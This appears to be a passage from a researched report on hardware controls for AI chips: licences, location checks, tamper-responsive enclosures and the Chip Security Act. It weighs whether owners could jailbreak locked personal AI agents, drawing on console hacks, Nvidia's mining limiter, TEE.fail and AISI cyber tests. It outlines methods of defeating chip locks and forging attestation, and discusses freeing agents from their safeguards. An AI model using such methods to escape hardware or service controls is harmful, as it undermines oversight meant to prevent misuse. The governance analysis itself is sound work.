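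However, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) warns that this kind of start-up check is not fully resistant to physical attacks. The most common attack, it says, is to glitch the chip's voltage while it checks a signature. The 2013 Xbox One was opened with the same kind of attack, even though its designers had prepared for glitching. Known defences include repeating the check.

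*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a design for future chips that addresses this weakness. Thousands of small security blocks would be spread across the chip, each checking separately for a current authorisation, so an attacker who defeated one check would gain very little. This should help a great deal against glitching, since the Xbox One attack was slow even though it needed only two glitches in one start-up. It would help less against a mistake in the block's design, which every copy would share, and not at all if someone stole the key that signs the licences.

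### Chips that report where they are

A second kind of proposal would leave the chip running but make it show roughly where it is. A landmark, which is a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip an unpredictable number. The chip signs the number with its own private key and returns it, and the landmark measures how long the exchange took.

A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives after *t* milliseconds, the signal has gone there and back, so the greatest possible distance to the chip is

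200 × t / 2 kilometres

A reply after 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the landmark. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but can't make the signal travel faster. According to Petrie and colleagues, this method usually identifies only the country the chip is in, though a landmark close to the chip could give a much more precise location.

The method assumes that the owner can't copy the chip's private key. An owner who did could put the copy in another machine near the landmark and move the real chip anywhere. Petrie and colleagues say that existing security features are enough for a basic version, but that stronger physical protection for the key would make the results much more trustworthy.

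Honest owners might want such a system. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests they could use it to show that their chips had not gone to a banned buyer, which would make it easier to comply with export rules.

A maker could turn location reports into a restriction by having the chip slow down or stop whenever it can't confirm that it is in a permitted place. Petrie and colleagues point out that whoever ran the landmarks could then disable a particular chip by not answering it. They suggest hiding the chip's identity from the landmarks or letting the chip use landmarks run by several countries.

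### Enclosures that reveal or punish opening

The most ambitious design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned a three-part study of it, published in 2025. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second, simpler chip, called a guarantee processor, placed between the AI chip and the outside world. The guarantee processor could confirm facts about the AI chip's work, such as how much computation went into training a model, without revealing the model. It could also enforce rules, such as a limit on the size of training runs, by blocking any run that exceeds it.

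The enclosure could be tamper-evident, so that an inspector can see if someone has opened it. It could also be tamper-responsive, detecting the intrusion and then erasing the chip's secret keys or destroying the chip. Petrie and Aarne's options for destroying the chip include a voltage surge, thousands of tiny one-time switches built into it, and a material that burns it. The design keeps the destruction mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can set it off remotely.

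Such enclosures exist for small security devices, but an AI chip is harder to enclose. It can give off 1,200 watts of heat, so the enclosure has to let air or liquid through without leaving an opening for tools. Large computers also break often. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training of its Llama 3 model on 16,000 chips, which had 466 interruptions in 54 days. Hardware problems caused most of the unexpected ones. If technicians can't open an enclosure without destroying what is inside, the operator has to install spares or throw away more chips.

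The expected level of security has fallen since the idea first appeared. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) called it essential that the checks have no technically viable workaround, even through highly sophisticated physical tampering. A year later, Petrie and Aarne wrote that nation states could probably defeat the best enclosures available, though the cost per chip is hard to estimate. They knew of four products from IBM and a firm called Private Machines that had the highest rating under the main American standard. Nobody had publicly broken those four, though researchers had broken an older IBM device.

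Petrie and Aarne now argue that getting around a chip's lock only has to cost most owners more than they would gain. Microsoft used the same reasoning when it set out to make an Xbox One attack cost more than ten games. But a chip that helps train a frontier AI model is worth far more to a determined owner than a few free games, so breaking its lock has to cost far more too.

*SoK*, a review of attacks on circuit boards by Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor, helps explain why so many proposals try to put the lock inside the chip. The features an attacker must reach on a board are between a hundred and a million times larger than those on a chip, so the tools for attacking a board are much cheaper. Harrison and colleagues say that systems that must withstand nation states also need protection against attacks on the chip's own circuits.

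There is little evidence that a sealed AI chip would stay sealed. Researchers usually test each tamper-detecting sensor against their own set of attacks, which makes the results hard to compare, and few have measured how subtle a real attack can be. The makers of the strongest commercial enclosures publish little about how their products work.

Some of the quicker proposals rely instead on confidential computing, a feature of server processors that encrypts data in use and produces signed evidence of what is running. In autumn 2025 academic researchers published three attacks, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, that defeat this protection on Intel or AMD processors. The attacks require physical access to the processor and equipment costing between about $50 and $1,000. The TEE.fail team could also forge evidence that Nvidia's AI chips were running in their protected mode. Intel and AMD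 consider such physical attacks outside the feature's scope, and Petrie and Aarne note that Nvidia doesn't claim protection against sophisticated physical tampering either.

### Which owners the designers have in mind

Petrie and Aarne describe four situations in which someone might attack a FlexHEG chip:

| Situation | Likely attacker | Expected behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| National regulation | An AI company | Cheats only if it can avoid detection, using a few trusted employees |
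| Checking compliance with a treaty | A state | Cheats in secret, perhaps with hundreds of specialists |
| Enforcing a treaty | A state that openly breaks it | Could put thousands of experts to work on the lock |
| Protecting an AI model from theft | An outsider or a rogue employee | May need to break only one chip |

In the first two situations, a tamper-evident enclosure may be enough, because the owner fears getting caught. The proposals assume that inspectors can visit, that employees may report cheating, and that a company would struggle to explain many missing chips. The third situation calls for a chip that destroys itself, because a state that has openly abandoned a treaty doesn't care whether the enclosure shows damage. CNAS similarly separates minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings. It suggests starting with firmware updates that add an early operating licence, and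 then making chips tamper-evident, which could be enough where occasional inspections are possible.

The number of chips an attacker has to compromise also matters. A state that wants to escape a licensing rule might have to modify thousands or even millions, so a slow and unreliable attack might not be worth the trouble. A thief who wants to copy an AI model, however, may need to succeed only once.

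The table doesn't include a private owner with one device at home. Aarne and Petrie (2025) say in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that the technology's most distinctive advantages are in international governance. CNAS says that its mechanisms should mainly go on data-centre chips, but that limited versions on consumer graphics cards might be useful if those cards come under export controls. It would prefer chip firms to avoid the need for this by making consumer and data-centre designs more different.

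Petrie and colleagues argue for leaving small users alone because someone who wants to do a small amount of dangerous computing can always find an unrestricted chip. They call limits at that scale "practically always largely futile". They also propose a guaranteed minimum, which they compare to a bill of rights, under which small groups of chips would keep working after their licence had expired. Kulp and colleagues' second mechanism, the "fixed set", is similar in that it limits how many chips can work together rather than what one chip can do.

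These designs could affect people who own no restricted chip if an AI company encrypted a powerful model so that only approved data-centre chips could run it, with particular safeguards switched on. Petrie and colleagues think this could govern even very widespread use of frontier models. The lock would be on a machine the user never touches, and it would apply only to models the company had never released unencrypted.

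The hardware would take years to reach most of the chips used for frontier work. Petrie and Aarne estimate that makers would need one to four years to add it to their designs, and that older chips would then stay useful for frontier work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day the makers begin. Petrie and Aarne expected American export rules to create some of the demand. One of those rules was a January 2025 framework that set security conditions for data centres abroad, but the Trump administration withdrew the framework that May.

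### The Chip Security Act

The closest thing to a legal requirement is the Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025 and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved 42–0 in March 2026. Accounts of what it requires differ. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, which relies on a statement from the bill's supporters, says it mandates location verification. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) says it doesn't force companies to build in location tracking or remote shutdown.

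The Chip Security Act, as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether an exported chip has gone somewhere it shouldn't. The department could choose software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and regular visits by auditors would count. According to ZDNet Korea, the department could also waive some of the rules if they threatened American competitiveness.

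The committee's version is much weaker than the research proposals. It would not require a chip to stop working if it turned up in the wrong country, and it covers chips sent to or moved within foreign countries, but not those that stay in the United States. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so a company could move incriminating items off site before auditors arrived.

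In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said that Nvidia's representatives had told him the company could track its chips, according to an interview relayed by Newsroom America in *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster conceded that they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. He has an interest in the bill's passing, but his account is consistent with software that Nvidia had already announced.

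By early December 2026 the bill was close to becoming law. Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, had given the last approval needed to add it to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but it had not yet voted on this one.

Lawmakers have shown little interest in chips that people use at home. When the House Foreign Affairs Committee debated a separate export bill in January 2026, its chairman, Brian Mast, said Nvidia could sell to anyone it liked if the matter were only "war games on Xbox". Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) quotes him as saying the bill was about the future of warfare, not children playing *Halo*.

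### Nvidia's position

Nvidia accepts some monitoring but opposes giving outsiders the power to disable its chips. In August 2025, days after Chinese regulators summoned the company over suspected back doors, its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that its chips do not have kill switches and should not have them. He argued that a kill switch would be a permanent weakness that hackers and hostile governments could exploit. He also rejected the comparison with phones, because the features that find or erase a lost phone are optional software that the user controls.

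CNAS had tried to answer this objection in advance by saying that on-chip governance needs no secret monitoring or insecure back door. An operating licence would be public and known to the chip's owner. But Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a licence required for all use is in effect a remote off-switch. Knowing about the licence would do little to protect owners if someone stole the signing key or took over the licensing office. Petrie and Aarne themselves warn that states might try to plant weaknesses that would let them sabotage other countries' chips.

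In December 2025 Nvidia announced software that data-centre operators can install to monitor their own chips, including where they are. According to Reuters, the software estimates location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers, and the newest chips, called Blackwell, would get it first. Nvidia said the software only collects information and can't shut a chip down. Because installation is optional, a smuggler can avoid being tracked this way by not installing it.

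### The mining limiter

Nvidia has tried once before to restrict what owners could do with its chips, on consumer graphics cards. Early in 2021 gamers could hardly find a new card, partly because people were buying them to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Miners earned money by making graphics chips repeat a particular calculation as fast as possible. On 18 February Nvidia announced that its next card, the GeForce RTX 3060, would recognise this calculation and do it at about half speed. It offered miners a separate line of products.

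Nvidia's limit slowed down one kind of work but, unlike a console lock, let owners run any program they liked. Nvidia built it partly into the chip. A company spokesman said that the driver (the software that operates the card), the chip and the card's firmware checked one another, so that nobody could remove the limit by changing the driver alone.

Less than three weeks after the card went on sale on 25 February, Nvidia published a test driver that removed the limit in some configurations. It said it had accidentally included code meant for internal development. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but miners had already downloaded and shared it. The checks had worked as designed, and accepted the driver because it came from Nvidia.

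Nvidia responded as Nintendo had with the Switch, by changing the units it had not yet sold. From May 2021 it shipped revised RTX 3060s that needed a newer driver, and it added the limiter to newly made units of the more powerful RTX 3060 Ti, 3070 and 3080, which it labelled "Lite Hash Rate". People who had the first version of the 3060 and the leaked driver could still mine at full speed.

In August 2021 the developers of a mining program called NBMiner released a version that reached about 70% of full speed on the limited cards. Compared with half speed, that raised a miner's output by

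70 / 50 = 1.4

or 40%, without any change to the card. Other mining programs added partial bypasses of their own over the following months.

In February 2022 a criminal group called Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia's network, stole internal data and demanded that the company remove the limiter. Nvidia did not comply, and the group then published some of the data, including two certificates Nvidia had used to sign software. The certificates had expired, but Windows still accepted some drivers signed with them, and other criminals soon used them to disguise malware. A licensing system for AI chips would depend on its operator keeping similar secrets for as long as the chips were in use.

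On 7 May 2022, the mining company NiceHash announced that its software could fully bypass the limiter, running almost all the limited cards at 100% of their normal speed. The limiter had lasted 14 months from the launch of the RTX 3060, or about a year on the cards that received it in May 2021. NiceHash's customers only had to install a program, without soldering anything or keeping an old version of the software.

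The limiter was easier to attack than an operating licence would be. It had to detect forbidden work from the way a program behaved, so developers could keep adjusting their programs until the limit no longer applied. With an operating licence, the whole chip stops when the licence expires, whatever program it is running. Some of the FlexHEG rules would face the same difficulty as the limiter, because a guarantee processor that blocks only certain kinds of training has to distinguish them from permitted work.

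The attackers also had an unusually direct financial motive. Doubling a card's mining speed roughly doubled its income before electricity costs, and developers of mining software commonly took a small percentage of their users' earnings. This gave the developers a reason to publish bypasses immediately, whereas someone who finds a phone exploit may earn more by keeping it secret.

Ethereum stopped using mining on 15 September 2022, four months after NiceHash's announcement. In October Nvidia released a driver that no longer applied the limit.

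## What carries over from consoles and phones to AI agents?

Michael Steil's slogan "Linux is inevitable" was about consoles, but the reasoning behind it seems to apply to AI agents too. Nobody appears to have published that argument in full, so this version is a reconstruction:

1. Owners hold the device their agent runs on, and can attack its lock for as long as they like.
2. Many owners want the restrictions gone.
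3. Once somebody publishes a method, it works for everyone.
4. Chip-level control of personal AI agents will therefore fail.

People who favour controls on AI chips draw the opposite lesson from the same devices. CNAS treats the iPhone's block on unauthorised apps as a working precedent, and in December 2024 it described Apple's Secure Enclave as "highly reliable". *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, an essay on using hardware to govern AI, claims that "[i]f you control AI hardware, you control AI."

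### Who holds the agent, and who wants it freed?

A console owner has the chip, the software and the games at home. With an AI agent, the owner's device may only run a program that sends each request to a model in a company's data centre and acts on the reply. Jailbreaking the device leaves the restrictions on that model in place. The owner has the whole agent at home only if the model runs there too.

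Hobbyists already run open-weight AI models on jailbroken PlayStation 5 consoles, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jailbroken PS5s can now run local AI models*. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the numbers that determine its behaviour, so anyone can download and run it. One hobbyist ran a model with 27 billion of these numbers at 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per second. But the console had only 11.4 GiB of memory available, far too little for the largest models.

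One skilled person can be enough to break a lock, so it matters less than it seems whether many owners are motivated to try. Gaasedelen broke the lock on the 2013 Xbox One long after most people had lost interest in the console. The number of motivated owners mainly affects how many people use a method once it exists.

It is hard to predict how many people would want to free an AI agent, but the number depends on how much more a freed agent would do for its owner than a locked one. If the locked agent can already write code, book travel and answer letters, most owners have little to gain from freeing it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* predicts strong motives for tampering, because secretly evading the controls could bring economic or military advantages, but the attackers it names are mainly AI developers and governments.

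But an unrestricted agent might be worth far more to some people than the ten games, or about $600, that Microsoft used as its yardstick for the Xbox One. In October 2026 Sony paid a hacker known as Jordy $50,000, about 83 times that amount, for a PlayStation 5 flaw he had found with an AI model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hacker awarded $50k bounty for reporting bug to Sony* (2026). Jordy's work was legal, though, and nothing in the reports suggests that he needed a jailbroken agent. Jailbreaking an agent is profitable only if the locked one refuses the work, and much of the profitable work it would refuse is criminal.

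### Does one method serve everyone?

A single jailbreak method worked on every Switch for only a few months. Comptoir Hardware's *Pour jailbreaker la Switch 2, il a sorti Codex* (2026) lists the Switch Lite and OLED models among the later units that owners can jailbreak only with a modchip. Most software jailbreaks work only on devices running old software versions.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that physical attacks on AI chips don't scale, because even a highly capable attacker couldn't afford to probe or edit thousands of chips one by one. That is a good argument about a company with a data centre, but a person at home has only one chip to open. If 10,000 owners each solder a modchip into their own device, each pays for only one attack. The cost and skill required still keep most owners from trying.

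Like Petrie and Aarne, the same paper accepts an imperfect lock, and it relies on inspectors to find signs of tampering by the strongest attackers. Inspectors don't visit people's homes, so a lock on a personal agent would have to prevent tampering or report it over a network. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) notes that there is only limited evidence that tamper-proofing works in practice.

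Each premise is therefore true of some devices and owners. Together they support the weaker conclusion that some people will free some agents. How many depends partly on whether AI changes how quickly people find flaws.

### What AI systems have found in locked devices

In 2026 people used AI systems to find flaws in several well-protected consumer products:

| Date | Product | Result | AI system |
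|---|---|---|---|
| 25 April to 1 May | Mac with Apple's M5 chip | Working kernel exploit | Claude Mythos Preview |
| By mid-September | PlayStation 5 | Hypervisor flaw | Unnamed language models |
| October | Switch 2 | Control of system services, after about two weeks | OpenAI's Codex |
| Published 27 October | Safari browser and Android lock screen, among others | Five working attacks | Unreleased Anthropic model |

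The M5 exploit got past Apple's Memory Integrity Enforcement. Calif, the security company behind the exploit, says Mythos Preview found the flaws quickly because they belonged to known types, but bypassing such a new protection still took human experts. Calif's chief executive, Thai Duong, gave the Wall Street Journal the same account, as Shrivastava reports in *Apple spent years securing Mac, researchers broke it with Mythos in days*. Michał Zalewski, a former Google security researcher who reviewed the work, warned against overstating what current AI systems can do, but agreed that they now contribute to serious research.

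Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) reports attacks on Chrome, Windows, Linux and the two products in the table, made with a model that the public can't use. Anthropic has an interest in showing how capable its models are.

None of these results involved breaking a boot ROM. An AI system can't solder, and a glitching attack requires equipment attached to the chip. But Hajhamid's setup already let Codex work on a console that kept crashing, and finding the right timing for a glitch is mostly repetition. An agent could probably supervise that search once someone had connected the equipment.

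The PlayStation 5 flaw shows a less obvious effect of AI. PlayCentral's *PS5-Hypervisor-Exploit* (2026) says that Andy Nguyen, the researcher Sony had rewarded in 2020 for a PlayStation 4 flaw, found it in 2025 and kept it secret. He wanted to wait at least until the release of *Grand Theft Auto VI* on 19 November 2026. New games often require the newest system software, so waiting would have let owners update their consoles for the game and still install Linux.

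Jordy and at least one other person used AI models to find the same flaw. Jordy had agreed to wait before reporting it, but he feared someone else would claim the bounty first, so he reported it. Tom's Hardware says Sony fixed the flaw in version 14.20 on 21 October, though Matteo had reported that version 14.10 fixed it. Nguyen announced that he was giving up PlayStation 5 work and complained that people who didn't understand their own hacks had taken over the field.

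Hackers often hold back a flaw so that it will work on more devices when they release it. If AI lets several people find the same flaw within months, holding it back becomes risky, and hackers will tend to release flaws or report them to the maker sooner. Such rediscovery was uncommon in the RAND collection, which predates these AI tools. Faster rediscovery would shorten the time until a public break, but each break might cover fewer devices. One case isn't enough to tell how common this will be.

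### How quickly is the skill growing?

The most systematic measurements come from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. It has set or estimated how long a human expert needs for each of a series of security tasks, and then works out the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, its November 2025 estimate was that this length doubled every eight months. In February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months. Over a year, those rates multiply the length by

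2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8 and 2^(12/4.7) ≈ 5.9

Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend. AISI says the curve is neither a forecast nor a law. Even AISI's longest task, which takes an expert 12 hours, is too short to measure the newest models properly, and only six of its tasks take eight hours or more.

AISI also builds simulated company networks for models to attack. In its April 2026 evaluation, Mythos Preview couldn't complete one called Cooling Tower. A newer version of the same model later completed it in three of ten attempts.

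On 1 December AISI announced results for Zero Energy, a harder network that its designers built with no deliberate route for an attacker. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that AISI had not expected any public model to complete it in 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end, while GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the median successful run cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra.

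AISI had switched off the models' safeguards for the test. A configuration mistake also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended, and one important Windows protection was off. AISI nevertheless described the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

A company network is a poor substitute for a locked chip, but two details are relevant to consoles and phones. The models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which is much of what a console hacker does. The network also had no security team to notice the models, which makes the result less informative about real companies but matches the situation of an owner working unwatched at home.

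Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* comes closer to the problem of a locked device, because Irregular, a security firm, tests models on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the challenges that Irregular rates as hard, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite". If opening a modern boot ROM belongs in that category, it was still beyond both models.

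### Makers have the same tools

Makers can use AI to find flaws in their own products before others do. Engadget's *Security researchers, aided by Anthropic's Mythos, claim to have breached macOS* lists Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia among the companies that can check their products with Mythos Preview under Anthropic's Project Glasswing programme. Mozilla said the model had helped it find and patch 271 vulnerabilities in one Firefox release. Kamel (2026), in *Apple's macOS Security Reportedly Cracked With Help From Claude Mythos*, reports that Apple, in its notes for macOS 26.5, credits Calif, working with Claude, for some of the fixes. That update came out about two weeks after Calif finished its exploit.

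Makers also have the source code, which hobbyists lack, and can search it for flaws before release. But they must deal with the flaws that outsiders find too. Tom's Hardware reports that AI-generated submissions have swamped several bounty programmes and that Google has frozen its own until 2027. People who can't get paid for reporting a flaw have less reason to keep it quiet.

Owners have a timing advantage in attacking the boot ROM because they can try each new AI model on it for as long as the device works, while the maker has to check the code with the best AI available before the chip is produced. A boot ROM that goes on sale in 2027 may have to withstand the AI systems of 2035. However, the code can be as small as the Xbox One's, which helps the maker because so little code can be searched very thoroughly.

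A maker can't recall an AI device once somebody has jailbroken it, and the device may keep its value better than a jailbroken console. A jailbroken PlayStation 5 on old software can't run new games that require updates. But the same machine has become more useful for running AI models, since it can now run models that didn't exist when Sony designed it.

The best-protected devices still give reason to expect that locks on AI devices would take longer to break. The Xbox One's boot ROM held for more than 12 years, and no public jailbreak is known for the iPhone 16 or later models. The maker of a locked AI device could copy much of what Microsoft and Apple did. However, these locks held mostly during years when hobbyists didn't yet have AI that could help them, and both companies gave owners other ways to run some of their own software.

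### Refusing service to a freed agent

Microsoft kept modified Xbox 360s off Xbox Live even though it couldn't repair them. A company that runs an AI model in its own data centre could similarly cut off a freed agent's access to the model. This would be a greater penalty than losing Xbox Live, because an agent can do very little without its model.

The company can also leave the agent connected and have the model refuse particular requests. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur quotes AISI's point that safeguards and monitoring stand between a frontier model's abilities and an attacker. Jailbreaking a phone or console at home doesn't affect either one.

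Other services might refuse freed agents too. CNAS points out that many multiplayer games already use a security chip in the player's computer to prevent cheating. A bank could require an agent to prove that it was running approved software. This would work only if the owner couldn't get the key that signs the proof, and TEE.fail showed that such proofs can be forged for Nvidia's AI chips. An agent that uses an ordinary web browser might also pass for a person.

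Legal penalties could get heavier, but there is little sign of that yet. American law already bans trafficking in jailbreaking tools, and Gary Bowser went to prison for it. The Chip Security Act would change little for owners at home, since CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* says the draft explicitly excludes consumer hardware. Tougher laws would probably deter sellers and curious owners most, because someone who wants an agent for a serious crime has already accepted the risk of a long sentence.

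### Owners who need not break anything

An owner who dislikes the restrictions on a locked agent can run an open-weight model on an ordinary computer. Console owners have no such easy substitute. Nintendo's games, for example, are officially available only on Nintendo's machines.

The substitute, an open-weight model, is somewhat worse than the best closed models. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's estimate that open-weight models are four to seven months behind the best closed ones at cyber tasks, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. On the shorter tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched a closed model from February. AISI cautions that this doesn't show whether open models will repeat the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

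The gap was larger on the hardest work. AISI and its American counterpart tested the open-weight model Kimi K3 on 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser. The leading American models gained full control in 20 cases and Kimi K3 in none, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. But Kimi K3 didn't refuse to help with exploits, whereas the testers had to switch off the American models' safeguards. Diario TI reports that Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match the Zero Energy result during 2027.

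If he is right, a lock on a personal agent would deny a determined owner the best abilities for perhaps a year. Closing the gap completely would mean either restricting ordinary computers as well, which the designers of chip controls mostly don't propose, or stopping developers from publishing capable models. Models that people have already downloaded can't be recalled.

The strongest open-weight models need far more memory than a home computer usually has, so an owner who wants to replace a locked agent with one of them must rent hardware from a company that could refuse. Most people will keep whatever agent comes with their device. A lock might therefore limit what the typical owner does even if it can't stop the people it was meant for.

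### A rough estimate of how many agents owners would free

Three factors give a rough idea of how many locked agents their owners would free. The model is a simplification made for this purpose and does not come from any published study:

share freed = P × C × U

P is the chance that somebody publishes a working method by a given year. C is the share of devices it covers, and U is the share of those devices' owners who use it. With illustrative values of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.05, the result is

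0.5 × 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.01

or 1%. This is an average of two quite different outcomes. If nobody publishes a method, no agents are freed, and if somebody does, owners free 2% of them.

P, the chance within five years, is about 0.79 based on console kernels since 2013 and about 0.11 based on the boot ROMs of consoles and Apple chips. C is highest for the Switch's boot ROM flaw, which covered every unit on sale when hackers published it, and lowest for the first Switch 2 exploit, which Gezine guessed only 1% of owners could have used. The counts for U run from about 1% to 10%. The table changes one factor at a time and keeps the other two at their illustrative values.

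| Factor changed | Low value | Share freed | High value | Share freed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, chance of a public method in five years | 0.11 | 0.22% | 0.79 | 1.6% |
| C, share of devices covered | 0.01 | 0.025% | 1 | 2.5% |
| U, share of covered owners who use it | 0.01 | 0.2% | 0.10 | 2% |
| All three | | 0.001% | | 7.9% |

Coverage matters most, which explains why makers put so much effort into automatic updates and hardware revisions. The extremes in the last row are unlikely because the factors depend on one another. For example, kernel flaws are common but usually affect only old software, while the rarer boot ROM flaws affect every unit with the flawed ROM.

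The uptake figures are also flawed as values for U. They give jailbroken devices as a share of all devices sold, including those that no jailbreak covered, so they already partly reflect C. The 10% figure for iPhones in 2009 is the least affected, because nearly every model then had a jailbreak.

AI could raise U above any level in the console record. Many owners never jailbroke their devices because it was tedious or they were afraid of ruining them. If an agent could carry out the steps, and half of the covered owners asked it to, the illustrative result would rise from 1% to 10%. An agent can't help with soldering. A locked agent might also refuse to help, but the owner could ask a different model.

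### Is 1% a lot?

A console maker can tolerate 1% of owners breaking the lock. Suppose there are 50 million devices, and each owner who breaks the lock copies two $60 games that he or she would have bought. On average, 500,000 owners do so, and the maker loses $60 million. Cutting the number of such owners by nine-tenths would cut the loss by nine-tenths. Each extra pirate costs the maker about as much as the last, so the average number of owners who break the lock is the right measure of the problem.

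The average is a poor guide if a single freed agent could do enormous harm. Take the same 50 million devices, and suppose that each freed agent has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster. If somebody publishes a method, owners free a million agents, and the chance of at least one disaster is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.63

With a 0.5 chance that a method becomes public, the overall risk is about 32%. Cutting uptake by 90% lowers it to about 5%, which is much better but still alarming if the disaster is bad enough. The one-in-a-million figure is invented. Zero Energy suggests that an unrestricted agent could seriously damage a weakly defended organisation, but Haigh said the test did not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened one.

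Even this calculation treats the owners who free their agents as a random sample. Someone who intends harm would look for a device that the method covers and use the method on it, just as a would-be pirate can buy an early Switch second-hand. For that person C and U are both close to 1, so only P matters. In the illustrative case, a determined person has about a 50% chance of getting a freed agent, although the average share is 1%. An open-weight model that is good enough for the purpose raises that chance to nearly 100%, whether or not the lock holds.

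People who think owners should control their own machines have the opposite complaint about the 1%. They object that the lock takes freedom and control from the other 99% of owners, who never escape it. One commenter quoted by Tom's Hardware wrote that "the whole point of exploiting PS5 is freedom, ownership, and control". NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* objects for a related reason to controls that could disable a chip without the user's knowledge and consent. AISI itself counts it as a benefit of open-weight models that no provider can change them or shut them down.

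Low uptake doesn't prove that locks are stopping owners, since many may be content with what they have. For supporters of owner control, the better measure is the share of owners who could unlock their agent if they wanted to, which is P × C, or 20% in the illustrative case. An official unlocking procedure, like the one on many Android phones, would raise that share to 100%, but it would also let anyone planning harm unlock a device without waiting for a jailbreak.
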